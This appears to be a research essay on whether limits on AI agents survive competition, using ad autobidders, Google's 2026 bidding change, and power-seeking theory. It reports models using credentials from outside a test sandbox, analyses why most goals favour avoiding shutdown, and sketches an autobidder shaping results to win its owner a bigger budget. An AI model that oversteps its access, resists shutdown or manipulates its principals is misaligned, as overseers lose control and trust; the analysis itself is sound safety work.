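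Every agent pays rent between tasks, and the system deletes any agent whose wealth becomes negative. It copies rich agents with small changes to their instructions and creates new agents by trying to correct the faults of bankrupt ones. These agents meet Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection far better than autobidders do.

Qi and colleagues started with agents that could each do only part of a task. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents' accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but averaged 43.9% across runs. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%. On questions about company finances, the agents averaged 52.5%, against 45% for the single agent. Selection contributed to this result. The finance average fell to 33.5% when Qi and colleagues stopped copying the rich agents, and to 26% when they stopped adding corrected versions of the failed ones.

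Qi and colleagues also tested whether a more powerful agent would take over the finance market. They added a generalist that could use every tool, while each specialist could use only one. The generalist's descendants multiplied briefly and then died back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to roughly five to eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for narrow problems, whereas the generalist accumulated broad instructions that were less useful for any one problem.

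This experiment gives better evidence than ad auctions do that narrow agents can survive competition. The specialists faced a rival with wider powers and had no owner to refund their losses or restore their settings. But it is still one experiment on one kind of task, and it restricted the agents' tools without limiting how much they sought or spent.

Wealth also has few uses in this market. An agent's bid is fixed when the agent is created, so a rich agent can't use its savings to outbid the others. Wealth keeps an agent alive and gives it more descendants, but the agent can't spend it on better tools or more computing power. The experimenters set the rewards and pay agents for success at the task. To test whether a spending cap survives selection, they would have to let agents set their own bids, give only some of them a cap, and let the winners spend what they earn.

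## Platform ownership of the bidding agent

Google sells search ads and writes the software that places most of the bids for them, including the rules for handling a budget or a cost target. An auction house is in a similar position when it bids for an absent buyer, up to a maximum the buyer sets, and earns a commission that grows with the price. The buyer can check that the price stayed within the maximum, and an advertiser can check its budget in the same way. A cost target is harder to check because the advertiser can see that it paid $10 per sale but not whether it could have paid $5.

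### One enforcer for every bidder

Google's control makes budgets very hard to evade. Google tracks what each campaign spends, and the autobidder doesn't hold the advertiser's money. Google's *Search campaign performance fluctuations* warns that a campaign may appear less often as it nears its daily or monthly limit. An advertiser that uses its own software to bid in the search auctions still has to give each campaign a budget, so no rival can get ahead by running an agent that ignores its budget.

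The platform applies the same rule to all advertisers, so they don't need to trust each other. This avoids the secret cheating that made a shared limit fragile in Miller and colleagues' model.

Google also has a good reason to stay within advertisers' budgets. A shop that set a budget of $1,000 and got a bill for $5,000 would probably stop advertising, and other shops would hear about it. But Google has less reason to get advertisers as much as possible for their money, since their spending is its revenue.

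### What Google changed in August 2026

On August 17, 2026, Google began changing how its autobidder treats budget-limited campaigns that have a cost target, and it finished on August 27 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). Until then, these campaigns often paid less per conversion than their targets. Google gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that had been paying $5 per conversion. After the change, its average cost would move toward $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. If that campaign has $1,000 to spend and its average cost reaches $10, it gets 100 conversions instead of 200.

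The mathematics of autobidding predicts the old result, because a cost target has no effect on bids when the budget runs out first.

In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, Vallaeys compares Google's change to sending a colleague out for office snacks with $100 and an instruction to average no more than $2 per snack. Under the old behavior, the colleague finds snacks at $1 and returns with a hundred. Under the new behavior, the colleague aims for $2 and returns with fifty. Google now treats the upper limit as a target. Vallaeys, who runs a company that sells software for managing Google ads, describes this as a change in which instruction takes priority when budget and efficiency conflict, but a hundred snacks at $1 satisfied both instructions.

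Google has not published how the new bidding works. According to a Google slide that Rijo describes, the old system automatically lowered its bids when a campaign was short of budget. Lower bids make the money last and win only the cheaper auctions. If the software no longer lowers them, the campaign bids as though it had plenty of money, buys cheap and expensive conversions alike, and has to sit out some auctions to stay within its budget. Vallaeys lists other possibilities, including changes in when campaigns spend during the day and in how those that run on several Google services divide their spending among them.

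The change covered search, shopping, travel, Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns. (Demand Gen places ads on services such as YouTube.) Display and hotel campaigns already worked the new way, and app campaigns kept the old one. Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* announced the change in June as the last of three updates.

### Google's case for the change

Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* gives predictability as the reason for the change. A campaign that beats its target while limited by its budget may get much worse results when the advertiser raises that budget. Google also says that campaigns with enough budget already aimed for their targets, so the change made the setting work the same way in every campaign. The auction rules did not change, and Google promised that daily and monthly budgets "will always be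 respected".

Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* reports an example from Aaron Levy, who works in search advertising. A campaign pays $8 per conversion against a target of $12. If the advertiser doubles its budget, the cost might jump to $16. That jump would make budgets hard to plan, but it is partly a different problem from the one Google fixed. A bidder that treated $12 as a firm ceiling on the average cost would let it rise no higher than $12. Google could have enforced that ceiling without making the campaign less efficient at its original budget.

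Even with a firm ceiling, costs would rise as the budget grew. The earlier market shows how the new behavior affects this increase. That market has 150 conversions for sale, 100 at $4 and 50 at $16. Each is worth $10 to the advertiser, whose cost target is $8.

| Budget | Old: conversions | Old: advertiser's profit | New: conversions | New: advertiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100 | $600 | 50 | $100 |
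| $800 | 125 | $450 | 100 | $200 |
| $1,200 | 150 | $300 | 150 | $300 |

The old columns assume that the software buys the cheapest conversions first, and the new columns assume that it hits the $8 average exactly. The new behavior is easier to plan around because every extra $400 buys another 50 conversions, but the advertiser pays the higher average from the start. At $1,200, the advertiser gets the same result under both.

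The table also shows how Google could gain without exceeding anyone's budget. The advertiser's most profitable budget was $400 under the old behavior, but it is $1,200 under the new one if the advertiser leaves its target alone. At that budget, Google receives three times as much and the advertiser makes half as much profit. An advertiser that understands the change can lower its target to $4 and get its $600 profit back, so the outcome depends on how many advertisers notice the change and work out the right target.

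Some advertisers suspected a motive of this kind. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Maggie Humphrey, an e-commerce director at a marketing agency, asked whether they were "simply sacrificing excess efficiency so Google can spend more". Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google to advertisers, replied to such complaints that the change would not alter what a budget-limited campaign spends, and that Google wasn't advising anyone to let the system spend more. The first point is correct as long as the advertiser doesn't change the budget. The second is harder to reconcile with Google's own guidance, which suggests keeping the daily budget comfortably above average spending and applying its budget recommendations. This doesn't show that Google made the change to raise budgets, but Google had an interest in that result.

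### The choices left to advertisers

Google did not change anyone's targets or budgets. An advertiser that did nothing therefore accepted the new behavior. For the campaign with $1,000 to spend, the main choices looked like this, assuming that the software reaches each target and that enough conversions are for sale:

| Advertiser's choice | Spending | Cost per conversion | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
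| Keep the $10 target | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| Lower the target to $7 | $1,000 | $7 | 143 |
| Lower the target to $5 | $1,000 | $5 | 200 |
| Keep the $10 target and double the budget | $2,000 | $10 | 200 |

From July 6, Google offered a tool that suggested a new target based on a campaign's recent results. Advertisers whose campaigns had fewer than seven conversions got no suggestion and had to work out a target themselves. Advertisers could also drop the target and switch to a strategy that gets as many conversions as the budget will buy.

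None of these choices fully restores the old arrangement, which Vallaeys calls a useful form of "dual control". Under that arrangement, a tight budget pushed the software toward cheap conversions, and a loose target kept it from overpaying if those ran out. With a $5 target, the campaign may fail to spend its budget in a month when conversions cost $6, while with no target it spends the full $1,000 even if they cost $15 each. Joey Bidner, a freelance Google Ads manager quoted by Optmyzr, had deliberately set loose targets in some of his best-performing accounts to give the software room to find new customers.

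Google can fairly reply that it made the software follow instructions more literally. Its help pages describe a cost target as an average to aim for, so advertisers who entered $10 while hoping for $5 had not entered the target they wanted. But many had built their budgets around what the setting actually did. Before the update, advertisers with limited budgets had controlled efficiency through the budget. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Video Q&A On August 17 Bidding Update* (2026), Marvin tells them that the target "will now be your efficiency lever".

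### What happened to costs

The longest-running figures come from the advertising firm smec. The median budget-limited campaign lost its 20% surplus within three weeks, so the same spending brought in about a sixth less in sales. That is a noticeable loss but much smaller than the one in Google's $5 example, where conversions could fall by half. According to Rijo, smec's staff agreed with Google's diagnosis of the old system and thought the change had worked as intended, but much faster than Google had led advertisers to expect.

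*Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026), by the marketing agency Amsive, compares the first week, August 17–23, with the average of the previous three weeks across hundreds of campaigns for dozens of advertisers. The cost per conversion in search campaigns rose 21%. Clicks cost only 4% more, but the conversion rate fell 15%. Campaigns with a target CPA stayed fairly close to their earlier results, while the return on ad spending fell 32% in campaigns with a target ROAS. Insurance and education advertisers saw little change.

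The 21% figure is weak evidence about the August change. Google had not finished the rollout when that week ended, and the figure includes campaigns with no shortage of budget. Late August may differ from early August for other reasons. Many conversions take days to appear in the data, so some sales from the test week may not have been counted when Amsive published on August 28. That would lower the measured conversion rate even if nothing had changed. Amsive calls the comparison observational and doesn't attribute the whole difference to Google.

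Both firms sell help with Google ads, so they benefit when advertisers worry about a change like this one. Neither ran an experiment. Google could have run one by changing the software for a random half of campaigns. It may have done so, but it hasn't published results that would show how much advertisers lost.

### Cheap clicks for advertisers with larger budgets

If budget-limited campaigns stop seeking cheap clicks, other advertisers can buy them. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* that Mike Ryan of smec found that clicks became more expensive for budget-limited campaigns after the update, while many cheap clicks became available to other campaigns. One advertising specialist asked Ryan whether Google had improved the system for everyone except the budget-limited accounts, and Schwartz thought it had.

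Amsive's data make the gain look less certain. Campaigns with room in their budgets got more clicks at lower prices, but those clicks led to conversions so much less often that each conversion cost more. The delay in counting conversions may also explain part of that higher cost.

The two firms also disagree about how budget-limited campaigns were losing auctions. In smec's data, they had mostly been losing because their bids were too low, and after August 17 they began to lose more because they had run out of money, as we would expect if Google had stopped lowering their bids. Amsive found the opposite shift. Advertisers who cut their targets in advance would have lowered their own bids, which might account for the difference.

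The bidders with tight limits had been getting better bargains on clicks until the company that ran them put a stop to it. This matters for the argument about bounded agents because, if smec is right and campaigns with ample budgets gained at the expense of those with tight ones, an outside observer might wrongly conclude that tight limits had made bidders less competitive.

Anyone who only counted limits would also miss the change. An unattended campaign had the same $1,000 budget and $10 target on August 28 as on August 16, but one of those settings now meant something different. To learn whether limits last in a market like this, we would have to record what bidders do under them as well as how many bidders have them.

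### What bidders are allowed to know

A platform can also affect a bidder's results by changing the data the bidder receives. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2023) simulated an auction for two ad positions, one that drew five clicks and one that drew two. The three bidders valued a click at 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each used Q-learning, in which a program tries different bids and gradually learns to prefer those that have produced better results.

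| What bidders learned after each round | Platform's average revenue |
|---|---|
| Everyone's bids | 7.20 |
| Their own bid and the price they paid | 7.79 |
| Only their own reward | 8.76 |

Hiding the other bids raised the platform's revenue by 22%. Almost all of the extra money came from the strongest bidder, whose reward fell from 9 to 7.46 because the bidder below it began to bid more.

The result is less damning for platforms than it first appears, because bidders that could see and remember each other's bids learned to keep prices low together, though no one had programmed them to collude. When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle bidder to raise its bid, the lowest bidder responded by raising its own, which made the middle bidder pay more. Within a few rounds, all three were back at their usual bids. Hiding the data mostly broke up this arrangement, but the platform's revenue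 still stayed below the 10 that standard theory predicts for competitive bidding. The simulation also had only three bidders, no budgets or cost targets, and up to 15 million rounds of practice.

Google has been giving search advertisers less data. In September 2020 it stopped reporting searches that only a few people had made, even if the advertiser had paid for a click that came from one. Industry specialists estimated that this hid at least a fifth of search terms. Google said it did this to protect users' privacy, and Decarolis and colleagues don't dispute that reason.

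In first-price auctions, giving bidders more data can instead raise their bids. Decarolis and colleagues mention a study by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which simple learning programs kept their bids below the competitive level unless they were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google gives buyers this figure on its display exchange. Simulations therefore suggest that Google's policy raises bids both where it shares data and where it withholds it. This could be a coincidence, since bidders in first-price auctions need the figure, but the policy fits Google's interests in both markets.

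### Bidders from other companies

An outside company can bid for an advertiser without selling the ads. Its clients could move to a competitor if it spent their budgets carelessly. Limits that lasted among such bidders would therefore be better evidence than limits on a platform's own agent that bounded agents can compete successfully. An outside bidder can also have a conflict of interest, for instance if it charges a percentage of what its clients spend.

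In search advertising, the platform decides much of what outside bidding firms can do. Decarolis and colleagues write that Google's limits on data put many of these firms out of business, and that several of the survivors stopped bidding for clients. We therefore can't assume that Google's autobidder became so common by bidding better.

Vallaeys recommends a more modest role for outside software. Google, which can process far more information about each auction, would still do the bidding, while the software would monitor the advertiser's actual profits and adjust the targets and budgets. An advertiser with such software could have noticed the August change quickly and lowered its target. But the software works through Google's settings, so it can only react when Google changes how those settings work.

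Google also supplies a tool for buying display ads. Emails from June 2017, published by the US Department of Justice, discuss a project called Poirot, which Google planned to launch as "Optimized fixed CPM Bidding" for advertisers that had set a fixed price per thousand ad appearances. A senior manager supported the plan and thought the experimental results looked strong, and another participant hoped to "realize the upside without creating confusion / disruption". The emails show that Google was changing how it bid for advertisers with fixed prices nine years before it did something similar with cost targets, but they don't show that those advertisers lost money.

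### Whether advertisers can leave

A platform that reinterpreted its customers' limits too freely would lose them if they had somewhere else to go. US courts have found that Google's customers often don't. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside search results. He found that Google could raise the price of those ads without worrying about competitors, and that it had charged more than a competitive market would have allowed. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that a second federal judge has found an illegal monopoly in digital advertising tools. (Vaheesan works for a group that supported the government in both cases.)

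Neither judge broke up Google. In the advertising tools case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered limits on how far Google can favor its own services over rivals' services, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. But *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. Even a sale of the exchange would have left Google running both the search auction and the autobidder that bids in it.

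Both cases were still open in late 2026. Google has appealed in the advertising tools case. In the search case, the government wants the appeals court to uphold the verdict and stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the verdict reversed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9. The liability findings predate the August change, so they don't establish whether it was lawful, but they suggest that advertisers who disliked it had little power to punish Google by leaving.

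### Who would run a general-purpose agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy headphones for no more than $100. A $60 pair would suit the buyer well, but the agent chooses a $98 pair. It has kept to the limit, and the buyer may never learn about the cheaper pair. A retailer that runs the agent earns more when the agent treats $100 as a target rather than a limit. An update could change how the agent interprets the instruction for every customer at once.

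Several kinds of company could hold part of Google's position over general-purpose agents, though none holds all of it in every market. The developer of the underlying model can change how agents interpret their goals. A marketplace can supply the agent that shops there. A bank or card company can refuse any payment above a cap without selling the goods or deciding what the customer meant. Keeping these roles apart would remove some of the conflict of interest that Google has in search ads, but it would also remove the single enforcer that makes ad budgets hard to evade, because an agent blocked by one payment company might find another way to pay.

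## Narrow actions, small repeated decisions and no route to wider resources

An autobidder that has spent its budget can't look for other funds, even though more money would win it more sales. Its restraint may therefore come from the limits on what it can do and have little to do with its goals. If so, developers couldn't expect the same restraint from an agent that had similar goals but could also browse the web and send email.

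Autobidding is an unusual case because the agent can only submit bids, the money from its sales goes to someone else, and it makes so many small decisions that its errors mostly average out. Each of these features is relevant to the well-known argument that capable agents will try to gain resources whatever their goals are.

### Why so many goals make resources useful

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently "unless explicitly counteracted". Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and an agent can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate, or instrumental, ones.

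*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the part about resources into a formal model. The model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions and acts in them, which may use up resources or produce new ones. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused, and they help whenever its best plan includes something it couldn't do without them. The agent may still build solar panels in a region it doesn't care about, since the panels eventually return more energy than it takes to build them. Its indifference to the region therefore doesn't protect the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding such a project never makes the agent worse off, as long as the project uses only resources that the rest of the agent's plan leaves idle.

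Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead count the goals that favor keeping options open. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into a rate per step.

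Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

Their main theorem rests on similar counting. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best state is one the agent can reach only by staying on. If staying on gives it nine states to choose from, the fraction rises to nine in ten. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any set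 of rewards favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. In this sense, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

### From useful resources to dangerous agents

The theorem covers optimal behavior in finite environments, and it requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behavior to the behavior agents learn. Counting also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good goals. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

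Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these gaps are too wide to support fears of catastrophe. Power might help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent might pursue some power without wanting nearly enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Counting how many rearrangements of an agent's rewards would make it stay on also reveals little about any particular agent, since one that gets its highest reward from being switched off will switch itself off regardless of the count.

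Thorstad also uses the theorem to argue against its usual conclusion. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there serves most goals best. If real agents would go there, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. If they wouldn't, because they would see that Dreamland is effectively shutdown spread over many states, then counting the options open to an agent is a poor way to predict what it will do.

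This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict behavior. It is a weaker objection to the simpler point that an agent with only one goal will probably take resources it can easily get. The bank example works because Thorstad has other values. An autobidder's only goal is conversions, so scruples can't explain why it stays within its budget.

### An agent that can only submit a bid

*Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) models an autobidder as software whose only action is to choose a bid of zero or more in each auction. It can't raise its budget, persuade the advertiser to raise it, copy itself to another computer or move the money to a different market. If it bids zero, it just waits for the next auction.

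Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action that produces no new resources a null action, and in their model such an action never helps the agent anywhere else. Within a campaign, every bid is a null action, because money only flows out. The argument for seizing resources therefore doesn't apply to an autobidder, even if all its assumptions about goals are true.

The argument about shutdown fails for autobidders in a similar way. Turner and colleagues write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". An autobidder can't do this, because raising a bid from $1.20 to $1.30 has no effect on whether people can turn it off.

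When its budget is tight, an autobidder passes up a click now if the same money will buy more later. This is a small-scale version of the efficient use of resources that Omohundro predicted, but it doesn't make the budget larger.

Because an autobidder has few options, its record is consistent both with a goal that would be harmless in an agent with more options and with one that would be dangerous. Similarly, we learn little about whether a driver respects the speed limit if the car can't go faster than 30 miles an hour.

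### When good results bring a bigger budget

An autobidder's one possible route to more money is through its advertiser, who may well raise the budget after a good month. Unlike the agents in Qi and colleagues' market, the autobidder doesn't keep what it earns, but to an outside observer, the larger budget looks like an agent gaining resources through success.

Whether an autobidder gains from a bigger future budget depends on how long a period its goal covers. In the standard formulation, it maximizes conversions over a fixed period and takes the budget as given. If that period is a month, a bigger budget next month adds nothing to this month's total, so seeking one would not serve the autobidder's goal.

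A longer period would change this. The shoe shop's autobidder has $1,000 a month. That buys 100 sales at $5 each, from people searching for the shop by name, and another 50 at $10 each. Suppose the owner will double next month's budget if this month's average cost per sale is $5 or less. With $2,000, the autobidder could also buy some sales at $15.

| Plan | First month | Second month | Total sales |
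|---|---|---|---|
| Buy as many sales as possible | 150 for $1,000 | 150 for $1,000 | 300 |
| Buy only the $5 sales at first | 100 for $500 | 216 for $1,990 | 316 |

An autobidder with a one-month goal would choose the first plan, but one with a two-month goal would choose the second if it could predict the owner's reaction. It would then be using its results to influence its owner, without any new actions. Some of the people who searched for the shop by name would probably have bought shoes without seeing the ad, so the owner might be doubling the budget because of sales that the autobidder did little to cause.

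The published formulations leave out how the advertiser reacts, but a platform could still end up with software that attracts larger budgets. If engineers test two versions and keep the one whose advertisers go on to spend more, they are selecting for that effect, even though neither version's objective includes it.

Raising the budget gives the campaign more to spend and the platform more revenue, but it serves the autobidder's goal only if that goal extends beyond the current budget. The autobidder's restraint therefore comes partly from the short period its goal covers, not only from its narrow actions. A developer who kept the same actions but lengthened that period might lose some of the restraint.

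### How closely a cost target holds

An autobidder can check its budget before each auction. In a method from *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022), it bids zero once the money left is less than the largest possible payment, so it never overspends, however many auctions it enters. A cost target applies only to the total across auctions, and the bidder has to learn how to meet it as it bids.

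Suppose no ad is worth or costs more than $1, and the target requires the bidder to win at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. For an ad worth v, the method bids v + v/λ. The number λ starts at 1, so the first bids are twice what the ads are worth. After each auction, the method multiplies λ by

exp(−g/√T)

where g is the value won minus the price paid and T is the number of auctions. Losses raise λ, which brings the next bids closer to v.

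With a million auctions, a net loss of $1,000 raises λ to about 2.7 and lowers the bids to 1.37 times the value. A net loss of $13,816 raises λ to a million. From then on, the bidder can lose at most a millionth of a dollar per auction, so the total loss hardly grows. The proof uses this to show that the bidder never misses its target by more than 2√T log T.

Without the constant and the logarithm, that limit would be 1,000 for a million auctions, or 0.1% of T, and 5 for 25 auctions, or 20% of T. The published bounds are looser, and not all concern overshoot. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the value a bidder loses compared with the best strategy. This bound grows roughly with the square root of T when the bidder sees the highest rival bid after each auction, and roughly with T to the power 3/4 when it learns only whether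 it won.

| Bound | Share of T, 1,000,000 auctions | Share of T, 25 auctions |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2√T log T (overshoot, Feng and colleagues) | 2.8% | 129% |
| T to the power 3/4 (lost value, Deng and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms) | 3.2% | 45% |

With 25 auctions, the overshoot bound is $32, but the bidder can't lose more than $25 anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing. Even with a million auctions, the bound is fairly loose. If the bidder spends an average of 10 cents per auction, including those it loses, the bound is about 28% of its total spending. This is a worst case, and real bidders probably do much better.

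*Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, which bounds the overshoot by how badly the software predicts costs, conversions and traffic. The possible error in its forecast of total cost grows with the number of ad opportunities remaining, so a steady misjudgment doesn't necessarily become harmless over more auctions.

A bidder can also avoid overshooting entirely. Feng and colleagues give a stricter version of the method in which the bidder starts by bidding exactly what each ad is worth, which never loses money in a truthful auction. Once it has built up enough slack to cover the worst possible overshoot, it switches to the more aggressive method. If it gains an average of 10 cents per auction, it will need about 276,000 auctions before it can switch. With only 25 auctions it would never switch, so it would meet its target but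 miss some conversions it could have afforded. An agent that makes few decisions can therefore still respect a limit if it knows a safe action and accepts the lost value.

### Decisions that don't average out

A bidder can meet its target on average while making individual decisions that nobody would approve. Deng and colleagues give an example, restated here in dollars, in which an ad is worth $50 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be zero or $100. The bidder wins ties and has to break even on average. If it always bids zero, it wins half the time for free, for an average value of $25. It does better by bidding $100 a third of the time and zero otherwise. Its average value and average payment both rise to $33.33, so it still breaks even, although a third of the time it pays $100 for an ad worth $50.

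Over a million auctions this is a sensible strategy. Someone buying one house would want a limit that applied to that purchase.

Auctions suit this kind of learning because no single mistake can cost more than the bid. Some methods also need each payment to be small compared with the budget, which rules out a purchase that would use up most of it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one such method, by Zhou and others, that works even if an adversary chooses the prices. If the best ads offer ten times as much value per dollar as the worst, the method secures at least 30% of the best possible result.

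Outside auctions, an agent may make mistakes it can't undo. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that nearly all research on learning from repeated decisions assumes an agent can recover from any error, which lets it learn by trying everything. Some measures of success also ignore permanent disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a problem in which an agent can end up permanently in Heaven or in Hell. An agent in Hell counts as successful by these measures, because all its remaining choices are equally bad and it makes no further mistakes.

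Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a product instead of an average. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision to get the probability that the agent avoids it altogether. Suppose the risk at each decision is one divided by the square root of the number of decisions. With 25 decisions, the risk is 20% each time, and the agent has a 0.4% chance of getting through all of them. With a million decisions, the risk each time is 200 times lower, at 0.1%, but the chance of getting through all of them is practically zero.

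Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent asks less and less often as the number of decisions grows, and its total risk approaches the mentor's. This guarantee suits rare or irreversible decisions much better, but it requires a competent person who is available to answer.

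### Agents that work through their users' accounts

Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can take far more actions than an autobidder. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, works through the apps its user connects, and makes progress between conversations. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites with the help of a password manager. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's competing agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

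Dots sometimes bring in resources. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television now sells for $300 less and requests a refund once the user approves. Another dot helps start a small business and keeps looking for customers as it grows. The money belongs to the user, as it does with an autobidder, but these are not null actions, and finding customers for a growing business has no natural stopping point.

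OpenAI keeps a person involved in some of the riskier steps, much as Plaut and colleagues would advise. Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. For purchases, Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so this limit may loosen as people come to trust the agents. Approving payments also doesn't prevent a careless email, unless the user has asked to approve emails too.

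Agents with more access sometimes go beyond what they were given. When Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), the models used credentials or files from outside it in roughly 3% to 39% of scenarios, depending on the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

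Thorstad could fairly say that using a stray password to finish a task is far from seeking power over humanity. Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits much better than the simple agents in older examples. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the sandbox results are a reason not to rely on good answers alone, since a model can give them and still use access it shouldn't during a task. An autobidder never has the opportunity to use such access, so we can't infer from its clean record how often a more capable agent would do so.

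### What a narrower agent gives up

Defenders of bounded agents can reply that developers choose which actions an agent has, and could restrict a general-purpose agent much as a chess engine is restricted to legal moves. An agent that buys headphones might be able only to search a catalog and order from an approved shop for up to $100. However intelligent it was, it could not borrow money or sign up for a second account.

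It would also be much less useful. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to be valuable partly because they can communicate, move money and search widely. An agent might negotiate with several car dealers, or take on jobs that people now skip because they aren't worth the effort. Shahidi and colleagues contrast this flexibility with Netflix's recommendation system, which can't suggest consumer or financial goods even if people's viewing habits hold clues about what they would like. The headphone agent couldn't ask for a discount, argue with the shop about a broken pair or buy from a good seller outside its list. Each of these jobs requires an additional action, and users who want the job done will ask for the agent to have it.

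How much an agent loses by having only a few fixed actions depends on the job. Shahidi and colleagues note that a home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer has many preferences that are hard to put into words. Such an agent could probably handle much of the seller's side. It would do worse for the buyer, who may need it to ask unexpected questions and follow up on the answers.

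An agent with only one kind of output can still have wide effects if that output is text. The online essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical model that only answers questions. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, have it write code for each one, and run the code. The model gives this reply because it is a good answer to the question, and has no goal of becoming an agent. The program is harmless until somebody runs it.

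The story is fiction, but it illustrates one reason bids are unusually safe. An auction uses a bid only to rank an ad and set a price, so a bid can't contain a plan that someone else might carry out. To make a general-purpose agent equally narrow, a developer would have to restrict both what the agent can produce and what people and other software do with its output. An agent that could only fill in an order form might be narrow enough, but it couldn't write code, give advice or explain why it chose one pair of headphones over another.

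## General-purpose AI agents in competitive markets

The ad platform enforces an autobidder's budget, and the advertiser absorbs any losses. Researchers have begun testing language-model agents in simulated markets without these protections, including some where agents hold their own money and can go bankrupt. Whether restraint helped an agent depended largely on the market's rules. Careful work disappeared where nobody paid for it, but restrained agents did well where the rules made excess expensive or where customers couldn't easily find a cheaper seller.

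These experiments come closer than ad auctions to the conditions under which Hendrycks expects competition to remove agents' limits. But most of them didn't vary those limits, and none seems to have had agents with a spending cap compete against otherwise identical agents without one.

### Selling answers that nobody checks

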